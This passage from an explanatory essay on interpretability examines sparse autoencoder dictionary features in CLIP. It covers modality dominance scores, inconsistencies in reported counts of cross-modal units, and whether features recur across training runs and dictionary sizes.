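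The pictures that activate image-wide features looked less consistent in the examples Ro and colleagues show, though some sets were still broadly related. These features may be polysemantic, or they may represent something with no particular location, such as a mood or type of scene. The score can't distinguish the two because it measures only how the activation moves. Someone who judges a dictionary mainly by features that highlight a clear object will mostly see local features.

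### Are dictionary features multimodal in the 2021 sense?

The multimodal neurons described in 2021 respond to several kinds of image, including images of written words. In research on dictionary features, "multimodal" usually means that a unit responds to both images and captions.

Yan and colleagues propose the Modality Dominance Score to measure this second property. The score is the size of a unit's activation for an image divided by the sum of its activation sizes for the image and its caption, averaged over many image-caption pairs. A unit with activations of 3 for an image and 1 for its caption scores 0.75 on that pair. Units more than one standard deviation above the average score count as image-dominant, those more than one below count as text-dominant, and the rest count as cross-modal.

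The reported counts for CLIP are hard to reconcile with this definition. The paper describes most units as cross-modal, but its removal experiment lists only 44 cross-modal units, along with 426 image-dominant and 554 text-dominant units. The definition would put those last two groups, 980 of the 1,024 units, at least one standard deviation from the average, which is possible only if nearly all of them are almost exactly one standard deviation away. The experiment also shows only slight specialization. Removing the image-dominant units reduced image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing the same number of random units reduced it to 75.7%.

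Researchers at the Kempner Institute found a much clearer division among SAE features in four vision-language models. Almost all the features that contributed most to the reconstruction were specific to either images or captions. This doesn't rule out multimodality in the 2021 sense, which concerns only images.

A dictionary might split the Spider-Man neuron into one feature for photographs and another for written words. Suppose CLIP represents 1,000 concepts, each of which appears in photographs and in writing. A dictionary with one feature for each concept, plus one for photographs and one for writing, would need 1,002 features, with two active per picture. A dictionary with a separate feature for each combination would need 2,000 features, with only one active per picture. Sparsity, the limit on active features, favours the second arrangement, but only a wide dictionary has room for it.

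None of the studies discussed here shows such a split, because none tests the same features on photographs, drawings and written names of the same subjects. Dreyer and colleagues found dictionary features in CLIP linked to text in pictures, but this doesn't show whether they also respond to the things the words name. The matching method of Klotz and colleagues could settle the question if one labeled pictures of spiders by form, then checked whether the feature that best matches the photographs also fires for the written word. If the words needed a second feature, the dictionary would have split a concept that the original neuron covers alone.

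### Would another training run find the same features?

An SAE starts from random values, so a second run could produce a different dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues list this sensitivity among the known limitations of SAEs. One study they cite, by Paulo and Belrose, reports that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

Similar scores in different runs don't rule this out, because two dictionaries can rebuild activations equally well from different features. In three runs of the main language-model experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, explained variance stayed at 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.001. They also noticed that one SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If many directions stay near where they started, different starts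 will lead to different features.

They used artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions to show how badly reconstruction can mislead. Some features were common and others rare, as expected in a real network. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. One recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three, including the BatchTopK and Matryoshka types that Pach and colleagues used on CLIP, recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A dictionary that rebuilds CLIP's vectors fairly well could therefore miss a rare concept such as Spider-Man.

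One could train several dictionaries on CLIP from different random starts and count how many features have a close match in all of them. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is a rougher test. In examples from Klotz and colleagues, the top four pictures for the features matched to "giraffe" all showed giraffes, in dictionaries of both 256 and 2,048 features. For "horse", the top pictures varied with the dictionary's size and sometimes included a dog or a bench. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may reflect how that dictionary happened to divide up CLIP's vectors, even if all its pictures show the same thing.
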